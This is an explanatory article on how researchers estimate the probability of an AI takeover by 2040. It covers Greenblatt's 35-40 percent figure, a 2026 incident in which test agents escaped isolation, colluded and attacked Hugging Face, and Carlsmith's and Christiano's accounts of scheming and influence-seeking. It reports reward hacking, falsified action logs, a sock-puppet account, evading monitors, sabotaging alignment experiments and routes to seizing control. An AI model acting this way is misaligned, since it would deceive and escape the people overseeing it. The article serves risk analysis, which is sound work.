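# How likely is an AI takeover by 2040? How researchers form, explain and compare their estimates

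## What is an AI takeover, and what does a probability of it express?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive control over the world and humans cannot take it back. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* traces the debate over superhuman AI to online forums of the 1990s. In recent years, researchers have begun to estimate the risk. In August 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that the chance of a takeover by 2040 was "maybe around 35 or 40%".

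People use similar names for several different disasters, so an estimate of the probability of an AI takeover needs a definition of the event. It is also not obvious what a percentage can mean for something that has never happened.

### Takeover, extinction and disempowerment

An AI takeover requires that no government, army or company could overrule the AI systems even if it tried, and that this lasts. If an AI system escapes its operators and runs on stolen computers for a week until engineers shut it down, humans have temporarily lost control of that system, but no takeover has occurred.

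The definition of an AI takeover doesn't depend on whether anyone dies. AI systems in charge of the world might kill everyone, kill many people while seizing power, or leave everyone alive and well fed but with no say in anything important. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), distinguished between losing control and dying in a September 2026 post. He expected humanity to lose control permanently if it built superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without more robust alignment. "If that happens then most people could die," he continued, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

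*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses "human extinction" literally, to mean that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, e.g., a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The paper defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, along with every realistic way of regaining it. People might survive this and even prosper.

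AI takeover, human extinction and existential catastrophe are different events, though they can overlap. If a terrorist group uses an AI model as a laboratory adviser to build a pathogen, then releases it and nobody survives, that is extinction and therefore an existential catastrophe. It is not an AI takeover, because the AI system did what its users asked and never controlled anything. If AI systems run every army and government and humans cannot remove them, but the systems treat people generously for as long as there are people, that is a takeover without extinction. Reasonable people disagree about whether it is also an existential catastrophe, because they disagree about how much of humanity's prospects would be lost along with control.

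Disempowerment is closer to takeover, and the boundary is less clear. Gradual disempowerment is a process in which humans lose influence step by step, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any seizure of power. If AI systems end up with decisive control that humans cannot recover, this fits the definition of a takeover, however slowly it happens. But a person who pictures a takeover as a coup may leave this case out of an estimate. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that delegating work to AI is not disempowerment as long as humans keep effective decision rights and could replace the systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans could also lose control through AI-caused disruption alone, without any AI system gaining that control.

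The phrase "loss of control" is common in policy documents and is broader than "takeover". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites a definition from the International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The Playbook treats this as a spectrum, with contained and reversible episodes at one end. At the other end, the definition taken literally would even include a world in which no one is left alive to regain control.

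In 2023, Paul Christiano could have given his probability of an AI disaster as 11, 22 or 46 percent, depending on what the questioner meant by a disaster. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces his estimates from that year. He put an AI takeover at 22 percent, and the death of most humans because of a takeover at 11 percent. He gave 9 percent to most humans dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war in the upheaval that follows powerful AI, and a further 15 percent to humanity ruining the future in some other way, such as by creating a permanent dystopia. The 22, 9 and 15 percent add up to his 46 percent for humanity having irreversibly "messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI.

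### Misalignment, reward hacking and scheming

Three terms for the behaviour of AI systems recur in explanations of how a takeover might come about.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an early version of a leading chatbot that produced threats to blackmail and hack a user. According to the report, it is unclear whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse.

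Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating on a task instead of doing it as intended. For example, a model instructed to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes reward hacking as a leading concern among people who build evaluations of AI systems.

Scheming is the most worrying of these behaviours and the hardest to observe. A scheming system hides its aims and behaves well to gain power later, so for a long time it may look exactly like a system with no hidden aims. Testing helps less than one would hope because models can now often tell when they are being tested, as the Singapore Consensus also notes.

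A system could show any of this behaviour and still be unable to take over the world. Sienicki and Sienicki list six conditions for an autonomous AI system to cause a catastrophe: capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence, strategic competence, and weak human safeguards. Neither consciousness nor hostility is on the list. A system can do harm without ill will by pursuing a badly specified objective.

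### Three kinds of cause

Estimates of the risk of an AI takeover usually cover three kinds of cause, not just misalignment, which is a property of an AI system. The first is structural, when incentives such as competition between companies or states produce a bad outcome that nobody aimed at. The second is an AI system that seeks power. The third is a human who means harm, such as a would-be dictator or a terrorist. The last two are both deliberate, because some agent wants the outcome or something close to it, but whether that agent is a machine or a person matters a great deal for prevention.

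Sienicki and Sienicki use four categories instead: autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment. The last two count as structural, because carelessness and haste can cause harm that nobody intends.

The causes can also combine. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that runs a podcast on global problems, Greenblatt described a scenario he called "sudden robot coup". The United States builds a vast autonomous robot army to compete with China, China does the same to compete with the United States, and each side is pleased with its own. Then the robot armies seize power. The arms race is a structural cause, since neither government wanted to hand the world to machines, while the seizure is a deliberate act by AI systems. Human malice would be a third cause if a general on one side had secretly disabled the safeguards on his robots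 to prepare his own coup, and the AI systems had used that opening for theirs.

If any one of the arms race, the general's plot or the machines' own aims had been absent, this takeover might not have happened. A researcher who attributes a share of the risk to competition must therefore decide how to count such cases. If each case counts in full towards every cause that contributed to it, the shares will add up to more than 100 percent.

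### What a percentage means for an event that has never happened

The percentages in this debate are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes that something will happen. An insurer who says that a house has a 0.3 percent chance of burning down this year can base that figure on counts of past fires, but there are no past AI takeovers to count.

Betting is the traditional way to give such a number a definite meaning. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AI systems take over the world by 2040, and nothing otherwise. Someone whose probability is 20 percent, or odds of 4 to 1 against, regards $20 as the fair price. She would buy the ticket for $15 or sell it for $25.

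The prices also have to be consistent with each other. If she would pay $20 for that ticket and $90 for another that pays $100 if there is no takeover, an opponent can sell her both. She has then spent $110 on two tickets, exactly one of which will pay $100, so she loses $10 whatever happens. To avoid this, she must price the second ticket at $80, which is why the probabilities of an event and its opposite have to sum to 100 percent. This argument requires only consistency, so a person who says 1 percent and a person who says 90 percent can both satisfy it.

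Someone who wins a bet on a takeover may be unable to collect or enjoy the money, but the same idea works without a payout. A person can compare the chance of a takeover by 2040 with the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 20 of them red. If they can't say which is more likely, their probability of a takeover is 20 percent. If the takeover seems more likely, more of the 100 balls can be made red until they can't choose.

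Many published estimates rest on an assumption, and this makes them conditional probabilities: the probability of one event supposing that another occurs. The usual assumption is that somebody builds AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most or all human work at least as well as people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a probability of 60 percent, and thinks that if it arrives by then, the chance of a takeover by 2040 is 30 percent. Without AGI she considers a takeover impossible. With a vertical bar for "given that", her overall figure is

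P(takeover) = P(AGI) × P(takeover | AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(takeover | no AGI)

= 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18.

Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 futures, of which 60 contain AGI by 2040, and 18 of those 60 end in a takeover. She can truthfully put the chance of a takeover at 30 percent if AGI arrives by 2040, or at 18 percent overall, and a listener who doesn't know which question she is answering may misjudge her view. A second forecaster might agree with her about the 30 percent but give AGI by 2040 only a 20 percent chance. His overall figure would be 6 percent, a third of hers, even though they agree about how dangerous AGI would be.

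### P(doom), from a forum comment to the headlines

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe. The Canadian newspaper L'Express, relaying a 2023 New York Times article, traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, with spreading it. The first use appears to be a forum comment by Tim Tyler, who was arguing against the alarm. He wondered why p(doom) had been "so consistently overestimated" and suspected that frightening people was good marketing. For years, the term was mostly used by AI researchers and the online communities around them. It reached a larger public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton began warning of catastrophe.

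On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He had spent three years training AI models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". In his account, Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race" because they trusted no one else to act responsibly. The Hindustan Times printed most of what he wrote in *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*.

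Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He considered the risk from present models low and worried instead about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

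Little of this was new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four similar warnings since 2023 from more senior people, and thought this one differed in its reach and political timing. Coxon's post had over 115 million views by the following day. Some readers also revived Tyler's old suspicion, taking Hubinger's reply for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation. That explanation fits Coxon poorly, since he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. It is harder to rule out for people who stayed, though telling investors that one's employer has no plan for controlling its product seems more likely to deter them than to attract them.

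The figures became less precise in press coverage. L'Express attributed the 10 percent to Coxon, who had given no percentage. A summary above the Los Angeles Times article used "this decade" where Hubinger had said "within the next decade", which could move the deadline from 2036 to about 2030. Coverage also used the word "doom" for different outcomes. Axios listed Hubinger's figure beside Hinton's 10 to 20 percent for human extinction and the 25 percent that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave to things going "really, really badly", which could mean a takeover, a war or some other calamity.

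Axios also noted that people inside and outside AI laboratories hear "10 percent" differently. Researchers may use it to express great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas passengers who heard the same figure for a crash from an aircraft maker's head of safety would refuse to board. Both groups can be reading the number correctly. A subjective probability of 10 percent sets the price a person would consider fair for a bet on the event, and that price is the same whether the person spent years on detailed modelling or chose 10 percent because nothing seemed to justify a much higher or lower number.

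## How did one researcher arrive at 35 to 40 percent by 2040?

Near the end of the August 2026 interview, Patel asked Greenblatt how likely an AI takeover was by 2040 across all scenarios combined, not only the one they had just discussed. Greenblatt thought aloud for a moment and answered "maybe around 35 or 40%", which the transcript prints with a question mark. Patel called that pretty high, and Greenblatt agreed.

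The 35 to 40 percent figure doesn't assume that AI will become powerful enough by 2040, so his probability of a takeover if it does must be higher, but he did not give it. If, hypothetically, he put the chance of such AI by 2040 at 80 percent and the chance of a takeover without it at zero, the conditional probability would be between 0.35 / 0.8 = 44 percent and 0.40 / 0.8 = 50 percent.

### The dates behind the estimate

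Greenblatt told Patel that he expects AI to be able to do all of AI research and development around 2030 or 2031. His median date for AI that beats every human at every job, including jobs it has to learn on the spot, is around 2033. Once he saw the first milestone, he would expect the second within about a year. His medians are further apart than that because the gap is much longer in some futures.

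These dates affect the final number as much as any of his beliefs about the aims of AI systems. If superhuman AI arrives in 2033, a takeover has seven years to happen before Patel's deadline, but if it arrives in 2045, the chance of a takeover by 2040 is small even if the rest of the argument is right. Greenblatt has also changed his dates. In February 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that AI had a 25 percent chance of being able to automate most AI research within four years and a 50 percent chance within eight, which puts the median in early 2033. Eighteen months later, his median was two or three years sooner, although the two questions were worded somewhat differently.

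Greenblatt expects the second milestone to follow quickly because of a feedback loop. AI systems that match the best human researchers would build better AI systems, which would do the next round of research faster. His median guess is that one year of this would bring four or five years' worth of progress at the current pace. He compared the upper end of that range with the jump from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Nobody could build data centres that quickly, so better methods would have to make up for the missing computing power. He estimated that this would take about eight years' worth of progress in methods. He thinks AI research suits such a loop because a program can check much of the work, such as whether a new training technique reaches the target in half the time.

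Patel doubted that the loop would produce AI that is good at everything. In his view, models have improved largely because companies paid human experts to write training tasks and judge the answers, and an automated laboratory would have no such experts to teach it how to run a chip factory or get a bill through Congress. Greenblatt replied that AI companies spend perhaps ten or twenty times as much on computing as on data. Patel countered that oil is only about 1.5 percent of GDP, yet the economy would halt without it. He was right that a small share of spending can be indispensable. But Greenblatt also argued that AI would not need to be good at everything to transform the world. Systems that excelled at designing chips, robots and factories would do so even if they were poor politicians, and people might understand very little of what those systems were building. Nobody has yet observed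 a fully automated AI laboratory, so both men were extrapolating on this point.

### From cheating to taking control

Greenblatt's main scenario begins with reward hacking. Companies train their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader (a person or a program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader fails to notice a cheat and gives it a high score, the training teaches the model to cheat.

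Greenblatt told Patel that early cases of cheating were narrow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, would write the expected test answers directly into a program instead of making the program work. A habit like that could hardly lead to a takeover, since no training task involves taking over the world. Newer models, he said, have a broader tendency to pursue whatever a grader would reward. They also mention graders far more often in their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. A system with this tendency might do something it had never practised if that would earn a higher score. The cheating is well documented, and Greenblatt referred to research that found the broader tendency in at least some models. He added that many of the striking cases probably resemble something in the models' training fairly closely, which would make the tendency less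 general than it looks.

Companies don't want to sell a model that cheats, so they build detectors and penalise whatever the detectors catch. Suppose a model cheats on 1,000 training tasks and the company catches it 950 times. The training then discourages cheating 950 times and rewards it 50 times. If the 50 uncaught cases have something in common, such as results that nobody can check for months, the model can learn to be honest in general but cheat on tasks of that kind. Cheating would become rarer but harder to find.

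Patel asked why punishment wouldn't just teach honesty. Greenblatt answered that it would to some extent, and that he did not know which effect would be stronger. The model might also learn to cheat only in a few unusual situations, which could be harmless in practice. This part of the scenario is based on a sound account of what training rewards, but nobody knows how much undetected cheating would outweigh the rest of the training.

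By around 2030, AI systems in this scenario do most of the work of building their successors. They are excellent at anything a program can check, such as making training faster, but careless about work that is hard to check. Much of alignment is hard to check because it involves predicting how a new training method will change a model's aims. The AI systems also write training tasks that no employee fully understands, so some tasks reward cheating without anyone noticing. Because their training has rewarded them for making results look good, they cover up problems they should report. Greenblatt called this a "slopularity", a pun on the technological singularity, because the trouble starts with sloppy work rather than a plot.

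People then can no longer learn much from overseeing the AI systems. At present, a developer who notices strange behaviour can often trace it to particular training tasks and change them, but only while people understand what the model did. In Greenblatt's scenario, AI systems are by now running much of the company and inventing technologies that even specialists struggle to understand. The company can use one AI system to monitor another, but if the monitor reports a conspiracy and the human investigators can't recognise one, they will conclude that it was a false alarm. They also can't train a better monitor, because they don't know which alarms were true.

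The last step is the takeover itself. A team of AI systems might have to develop a more capable model, and the company's staff might score its work. Building the model is hard, and it may be easier for the team to deceive the staff into believing it has succeeded and prevent anyone from finding out or interfering. In the extreme, that means taking control from every human who could interfere. By this time AI systems run armies of robots as well as laboratories, and when one group begins to seize control, others join in.

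Patel asked why such a system would take over the world when it could break into the company's servers, give itself a perfect score and stop. Greenblatt replied that if this kept happening, the company would secure its servers and train its models not to attack them. These measures might favour systems that plan further ahead. A system that could easily take over the world might also do so as insurance, because control would keep its options open whatever its task turned out to require. This is the most speculative part of the argument. It assumes that the desire for a good score, which in today's models varies from one context to the next, will become strong and consistent enough to motivate a seizure of power.

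### What the incidents of summer 2026 showed about motive

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using a computer much as a person would. OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to an internal research model and acknowledged that the agents were operating "under reduced safeguards". Greenblatt investigated the attack with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

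The test asked each agent to break into a program through one specified weakness. This was impossible on perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the tasks, which the designers had not intended. Even so, the agents rarely "gave up", according to OpenAI's report on the incident (quoted in Reece, 2026), and some turned to riskier methods as they spent more effort on reasoning. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

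Cotra explained in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra* that within four hours, the agents on the message board had a cheat that would have worked on every task. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got their answers. OpenAI was running no such check. The agents spent the next days on large joint projects to fool the check they expected, and those projects led to the attack on Hugging Face.

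In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined why agents joined the attack by having an AI model sort the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in learning about the scoring program or gaining access to it, and for about 60 percent this was the main motive. Roughly 30 percent mainly sought solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' attempts.

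The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol produced them, and copies of that model made up about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack. Its errors could shift the percentages, although it would take a great many to overturn a result of 97 in 100.

This is good evidence for the first step of Greenblatt's scenario. The agents committed a serious intrusion in pursuit of a score, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they wanted power for its own sake. One agent that had coordinated hundreds of others seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once it became clear that the company's systems were unrelated to its task. However, 66 of the 100 agents also showed a broader interest in acquiring shared infrastructure or login credentials, which might be useful for many purposes, so an agent that only cares about its score can evidently start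 collecting access to other people's computers.

The findings on deception are less alarming. The agents worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, they were trying to trick the scoring program. The researchers found only rare and weak signs that the agents meant to deceive people. That counts against scheming, at least in this incident, though the researchers could not rule out that they had missed stronger cases.

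Moral scruples made little difference. Agents often noted that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back from particular actions, but most carried on. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried to.

The investigation did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI found in its own inquiry that its models had become increasingly likely to probe their surroundings for weaknesses as training went on, which suggests that training was reinforcing this tendency. Greenblatt's scenario makes a similar assumption.

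Other companies' models have also broken rules outside their tests while reward hacking. Greenblatt told Patel about a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model, which he understood to be Anthropic's Mythos, tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. When the project's maintainer objected, the model created a second account to vouch for the change. The maintainer still refused. Anthropic has reported cases of its own, and METR has documented dozens more across all major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. All of these cases ended with humans in control, but none of them shows what a much more capable system would do.

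Greenblatt could not comment on the Hugging Face attack in the interview because the investigation he was part of was still under way, so listeners cannot tell how far the attack influenced his estimate of 35 or 40 percent. The main motive reported in the published findings is a wish to pass a test, which doesn't suggest that considering a takeover fairly likely led him to find sinister motives.

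### Other routes to a takeover

A takeover could also come from scheming in the full sense, where AI systems hide long-term aims. Greenblatt described to Patel a group of AI systems that have various odd desires and share a memory that people cannot read. One system writes into the memory that they should behave well for now and take over much later. The others read this and adopt the plan, so it spreads without any company having trained for it.

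AI systems might instead plant their own values in the next model while training it. The new model could then take over, perhaps years later, once it is in use around the world. This would require far fewer AI systems to cooperate than an open revolt, since only those in charge of the new model's training would need to take part. In the earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt added that AI systems could run unsupervised on a company's computers, because they would be writing enough of its software to evade its safeguards.

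The story he called the most plausible in that interview involves no visible conflict. People give the AI systems everything they need, and the systems cure diseases and build up industry while sabotaging the experiments that would reveal their misalignment. Everyone believes, possibly forever, that alignment has succeeded, so nobody notices the takeover.

A takeover could happen even if the first AI systems to run AI research are trustworthy. They might work hard on aligning their far more capable successors but truthfully report that they cannot finish in time unless humans slow development down. Patel said he would be sceptical of such a warning, because AI systems tend to repeat the opinions their training has given them. Greenblatt shares the concern and also fears that a company might wrongly conclude that its models had absorbed too much gloomy material and train them to be more optimistic.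 If development continued, the successors could take over even though neither the humans nor the AI systems that built them had intended it.

### Patel's objections

Patel compared AI systems to children. Parents punish dishonesty but don't catch every lie, and most children still grow up honest instead of waiting until their parents can no longer stop them from misbehaving. Greenblatt answered that evolution has given children social instincts, and that children are rewarded for cheating far less often than AI systems are. Patel pointed out that companies also have an advantage over parents, because they can expose millions of copies of a model to temptation and correct them.

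Greenblatt accepted this and said that, in his experience, models pretend to have finished a task more often than his human colleagues do. Patel replied that a teenager given too difficult a job would bluff too, so the problem might be a lack of ability. Greenblatt argued that a well-aligned system would admit it was struggling. He sees the worst behaviour on tasks at the limit of what models can do, and they will be working at that limit when they automate AI research. The analogy with children is weak evidence for either side. Greenblatt said he would not be shocked if AI systems turned out to be well aligned by the time they took over the research.

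Patel's second objection was that Anthropic's models have misbehaved less in audits, though the decline has not been steady, while companies have greatly increased the amount of reinforcement learning. If such training teaches models to cheat, one would expect misbehaviour to rise. The audits put models in staged situations, for example by giving them a chance to copy themselves out of the company's control. Greenblatt suspects that the models recognise most of these situations as tests. Patel then asked how anyone could refute a theory in which the problem is getting worse even when the audit results improve.

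Greenblatt replied that good results do count as evidence of safety and that bad ones would worry him more. Since early 2025, he said, he had expected misbehaviour to become rarer while the worst cases became more severe. This had roughly happened, except that misbehaviour had recently become more frequent again, for instance in OpenAI's published tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which he had not expected. His reply makes the theory only weakly testable. More capable models can do more damage when they go wrong, so rarer but more severe cases would also fit a much more hopeful view, in which companies are slowly solving the problem.

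Patel expected AI systems to cause billions of dollars of damage and kill people long before a takeover, and he thought society would then insist on a solution. Greenblatt agreed that such warnings were plausible but described two ways society might still fail to solve the problem. The United States and China might each decide that they could not risk stopping, or companies might train away the visible incidents and wrongly believe that they had fixed the underlying cause. He thinks it quite possible that unglamorous measures would be enough, such as testing systems thoroughly and being open enough for outsiders to check the results. But these measures would slow development, and he can easily imagine governments and companies failing to take them, as with the early response to COVID. This part of the estimate depends on politics as much as on technology, and Greenblatt has elsewhere given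 separate risk figures for different levels of political will.

Finally, Patel could not see why billions of AI systems, many of them from rival companies, would join a single conspiracy. He thought that training an AI system to be a good member of one firm should not make it join a worldwide uprising. Greenblatt replied that AI systems have more in common than it seems, because companies train new models on text that older models produced. As he recalled, engineers at Google DeepMind traced a model's habit of expressing despair at its failures to text from older models. They removed every passage that looked like despair, but a model trained on the remaining text still expressed it. Greenblatt added that AI systems might share memories that people cannot read, within a company, or between companies after a deal or merger.

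The Hugging Face attack supports part of this reply. Agents began to cooperate within hours of discovering each other, and some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how the scoring worked. Many of those that took this risk believed that the scoring program would disqualify them anyway, so they had less to lose. Wijk and colleagues also estimate that about 95 percent of the agents were copies of one model, and a researcher told them that these agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Researchers have therefore observed cooperation among copies with the same problem, but it is still a conjecture that different companies' AI systems, with different tasks and owners, would cooperate too.

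The discussion made Patel more inclined to believe that AI could speed up AI research considerably and that reward hacking could become extremely destructive. He still did not think a takeover was very likely.

### From the scenario to the number

The interview contains no calculation that leads from the scenario to 35 or 40 percent. Greenblatt gave dates and rates of progress, but he described the steps of the argument with words such as "plausible" and "pretty likely", which fit a wide range of probabilities, including both 60 and 80 percent. If the scenario had five steps and each had an 80 percent chance of happening given the ones before it, the probability of the whole scenario would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. At 60 percent per step, it would be about 8 percent.

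Greenblatt's estimate covers much more than this scenario, so even exact numbers for every step would not reproduce it. He told Patel that if a takeover happens, the reason will quite likely be some quirk that neither of them had mentioned. He seems to rely mainly on the more general idea that it is dangerous to let vast numbers of highly intelligent AI systems run the world when people don't understand what those systems are doing. The scenario gives a concrete example of that danger and shows that a takeover would not require a strange coincidence, but it gives no reason to choose 35 percent instead of 15 or 60. Greenblatt acknowledged that the arguments are complicated and hard to judge, and that he may be getting much of this wrong.

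In an online discussion in 2026, Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35 percent. He named it as his main reason for expecting mass deaths in that period. His figure matches the lower end of Greenblatt's range, but for 2036 instead of 2040. The two views are compatible if Greenblatt places most of his risk in the first years after 2033, his median date for superhuman AI, but he did not say how he would spread that risk over time.

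The two men's agreement is weak confirmation because they work at the same organisation and have discussed their probabilities of disaster with each other on a Redwood Research podcast. A similar figure from someone who had never heard their arguments would be stronger evidence. On the podcast, Greenblatt began by saying that his answer would depend on how the event was defined.

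## Does a takeover need an AI that wants power?

In Greenblatt's main scenario, AI systems take over the world to get a good score. Other researchers have described AI systems that want power more directly, and several have argued that people could lose control even if no person or AI system tried to take it from them. If they are right, a takeover doesn't need an AI that wants power, and the warning signs would depend on how it happened. A hidden plan might be detectable in a model's reasoning, whereas an unplanned loss of control would be detectable, if at all, in wages, tax revenues and laws.

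### Scheming

The most deliberate route is scheming, the subject of Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023). The schemers he describes behave well during training in order to gain power later, which may be for other AI systems as well as for themselves. Suppose a company trains a model to write software, and the model somehow develops the goal of maximising the number of data centres over the next hundred years. The company will retrain the model if its behaviour reveals this goal, but will probably leave the goal intact and give the model more responsibility if it writes excellent software.

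A model has to meet three conditions before it can scheme. It must understand that it is being trained and what the training rewards. It must care about what happens after the "episode", the period over which training rewards results. And it must conclude that a good score now will help it get what it wants later.

Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent, though he said he was "just pulling a number from my gut". The estimate is for a model that is somewhat more capable than humans, aware of its situation and consistent in pursuing its goals, and that was trained with the standard methods of 2023 on long and varied real-world tasks. He had estimated the probability of takeover separately, in an earlier report on power-seeking AI. A schemer may never get a chance to seize power, but a world with many different models gives scheming many chances to arise.

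Carlsmith's main reason for concern is that far more goals lead to a good score through scheming than without it. A model that does well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards it for collecting gold coins, its goal must be the coins, the reward, or something that nearly always comes with them. A schemer can have long-term goals as varied as paperclips, staples or happiness, because any of these gives it a reason to score well now. Carlsmith doesn't treat this difference in numbers as decisive, since training might favour models that don't scheme, even if far fewer of them are possible. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is a poor guide to where Bob ate last night, because he may simply prefer Mexican food.

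Scheming might also fail to advance the model's goal. Training keeps adjusting a model while it schemes, and the adjustments could change the goal it is trying to protect. Carlsmith imagined a person stacking bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine rewires his brain to make him better at stacking. By the end, he may care more about bricks than charity. Even if the goal survived, the schemer might have to rely on a later, stronger model to act on it, and could influence that model only indirectly.

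Scheming also takes extra reasoning. Carlsmith imagined a network that can take at most 10,000 reasoning steps in a row and uses ten of them, or 0.1 percent, to work out why it should please its trainers. Scheming would allow the network to have a simpler goal, but he estimated that this would reduce its storage by at most 0.0001 percent. If training rewards efficiency, it should therefore work against schemers, and it can be a powerful filter. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, a hundred training updates that each ruled out half of the remaining schemers would cancel the advantage. Carlsmith called his comparison of reasoning and storage a toy calculation and doubted that it would carry over to models with more memory. Today's models often reason at length before they act, so ten extra steps would add very little.

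Training rewards only results within the episode, so it penalises a long-term aim whenever that aim leads a model to sacrifice some of its score for a later benefit. A critic can ask why training would produce long-term aims at all. One reason is commercial, since companies want agents that pursue goals over months, such as making as much money as possible in the next year. The penalty also works only until the model understands that it is being trained. After that, a model with a long-term aim will deliberately score as well as it can, so training has nothing to penalise. Training is therefore more likely to remove long-term aims that appear before the model has this understanding. Models can now often tell when someone is testing them, so developers may not have much time left to remove such aims this way.

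The Hugging Face investigation could have uncovered a plot against people but didn't. That should lower an estimate like Carlsmith's 25 percent, but only a little, because an AI that schemed competently would leave few signs.

### Systems that seek influence

In his March 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano argued that a system that wants influence will do well in training, because doing well is a good way to get influence. This resembles Carlsmith's argument but requires less planning. Christiano had in mind patterns of behaviour that tend to increase their own influence, as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth do. Such a pattern could exist inside a single model or in an economy of interacting models, and it could come to dominate unless people managed to suppress it.

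In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems at first make themselves useful. They earn money for their owners and give sensible policy advice so that more people will consult them. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money. People understand the danger in general but can't measure it, and the remedies are expensive. Then, during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, some automated systems stop working as intended. This makes the crisis worse and pushes other systems into situations their training did not prepare them for. Systems that cooperated while it benefited them now have more to gain by securing their position after the collapse. If society has become too dependent on these systems, it can't recover. Christiano also described a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and the machines ignore it.

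Christiano considered it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He acknowledged that training changes models gradually, so a model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough for influence-seeking to earn it a good score. But he thought that later training could just as easily strengthen a desire for influence as correct the model's imperfect idea of its task.

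People would presumably notice the early failures and build defences. Christiano worried that if they dealt well with small failures, they might never experience the medium-sized ones that would prompt a serious effort. He also argued that defences against systems more sophisticated than humans would have to consist of AI systems, which might seek influence themselves. That is a reason to distrust automated defences, but not proof that they must fail. A company would avoid this problem if it could build one kind of monitor that was reliable and about as capable as the systems it watched.

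### AI systems that want a good score

Greenblatt's scenario falls between those in which AI systems seek power and those in which nobody intends a takeover. Its score-seeking systems would deliberately seize control if that raised their score, but they bear people no ill will and want power only as a means to a higher score. Carlsmith puts such systems in a separate class, "reward-on-the-episode seekers", and finds them less frightening than schemers, partly because they respond to honest tests. If a company credibly offers a higher score for revealing a way to cheat, a score-seeker has a strong reason to reveal it, while a schemer may prefer to keep quiet.

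Carlsmith thought that systems with such narrow interests might still try to escape or take over, especially if the episode was long. An episode that lasts an afternoon leaves little time for a takeover and little to gain from one. Greenblatt told Patel that training models not to hack their own scores might also produce a model that cared about a broader goal. If its task was to design the next great iPhone, it would want to make better iPhones and would be willing to take over the world to do so. It would also have a long-term aim and a reason to hide it, so attempts to stop score-seeking could conceivably produce a schemer.

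### When nobody aims at a takeover

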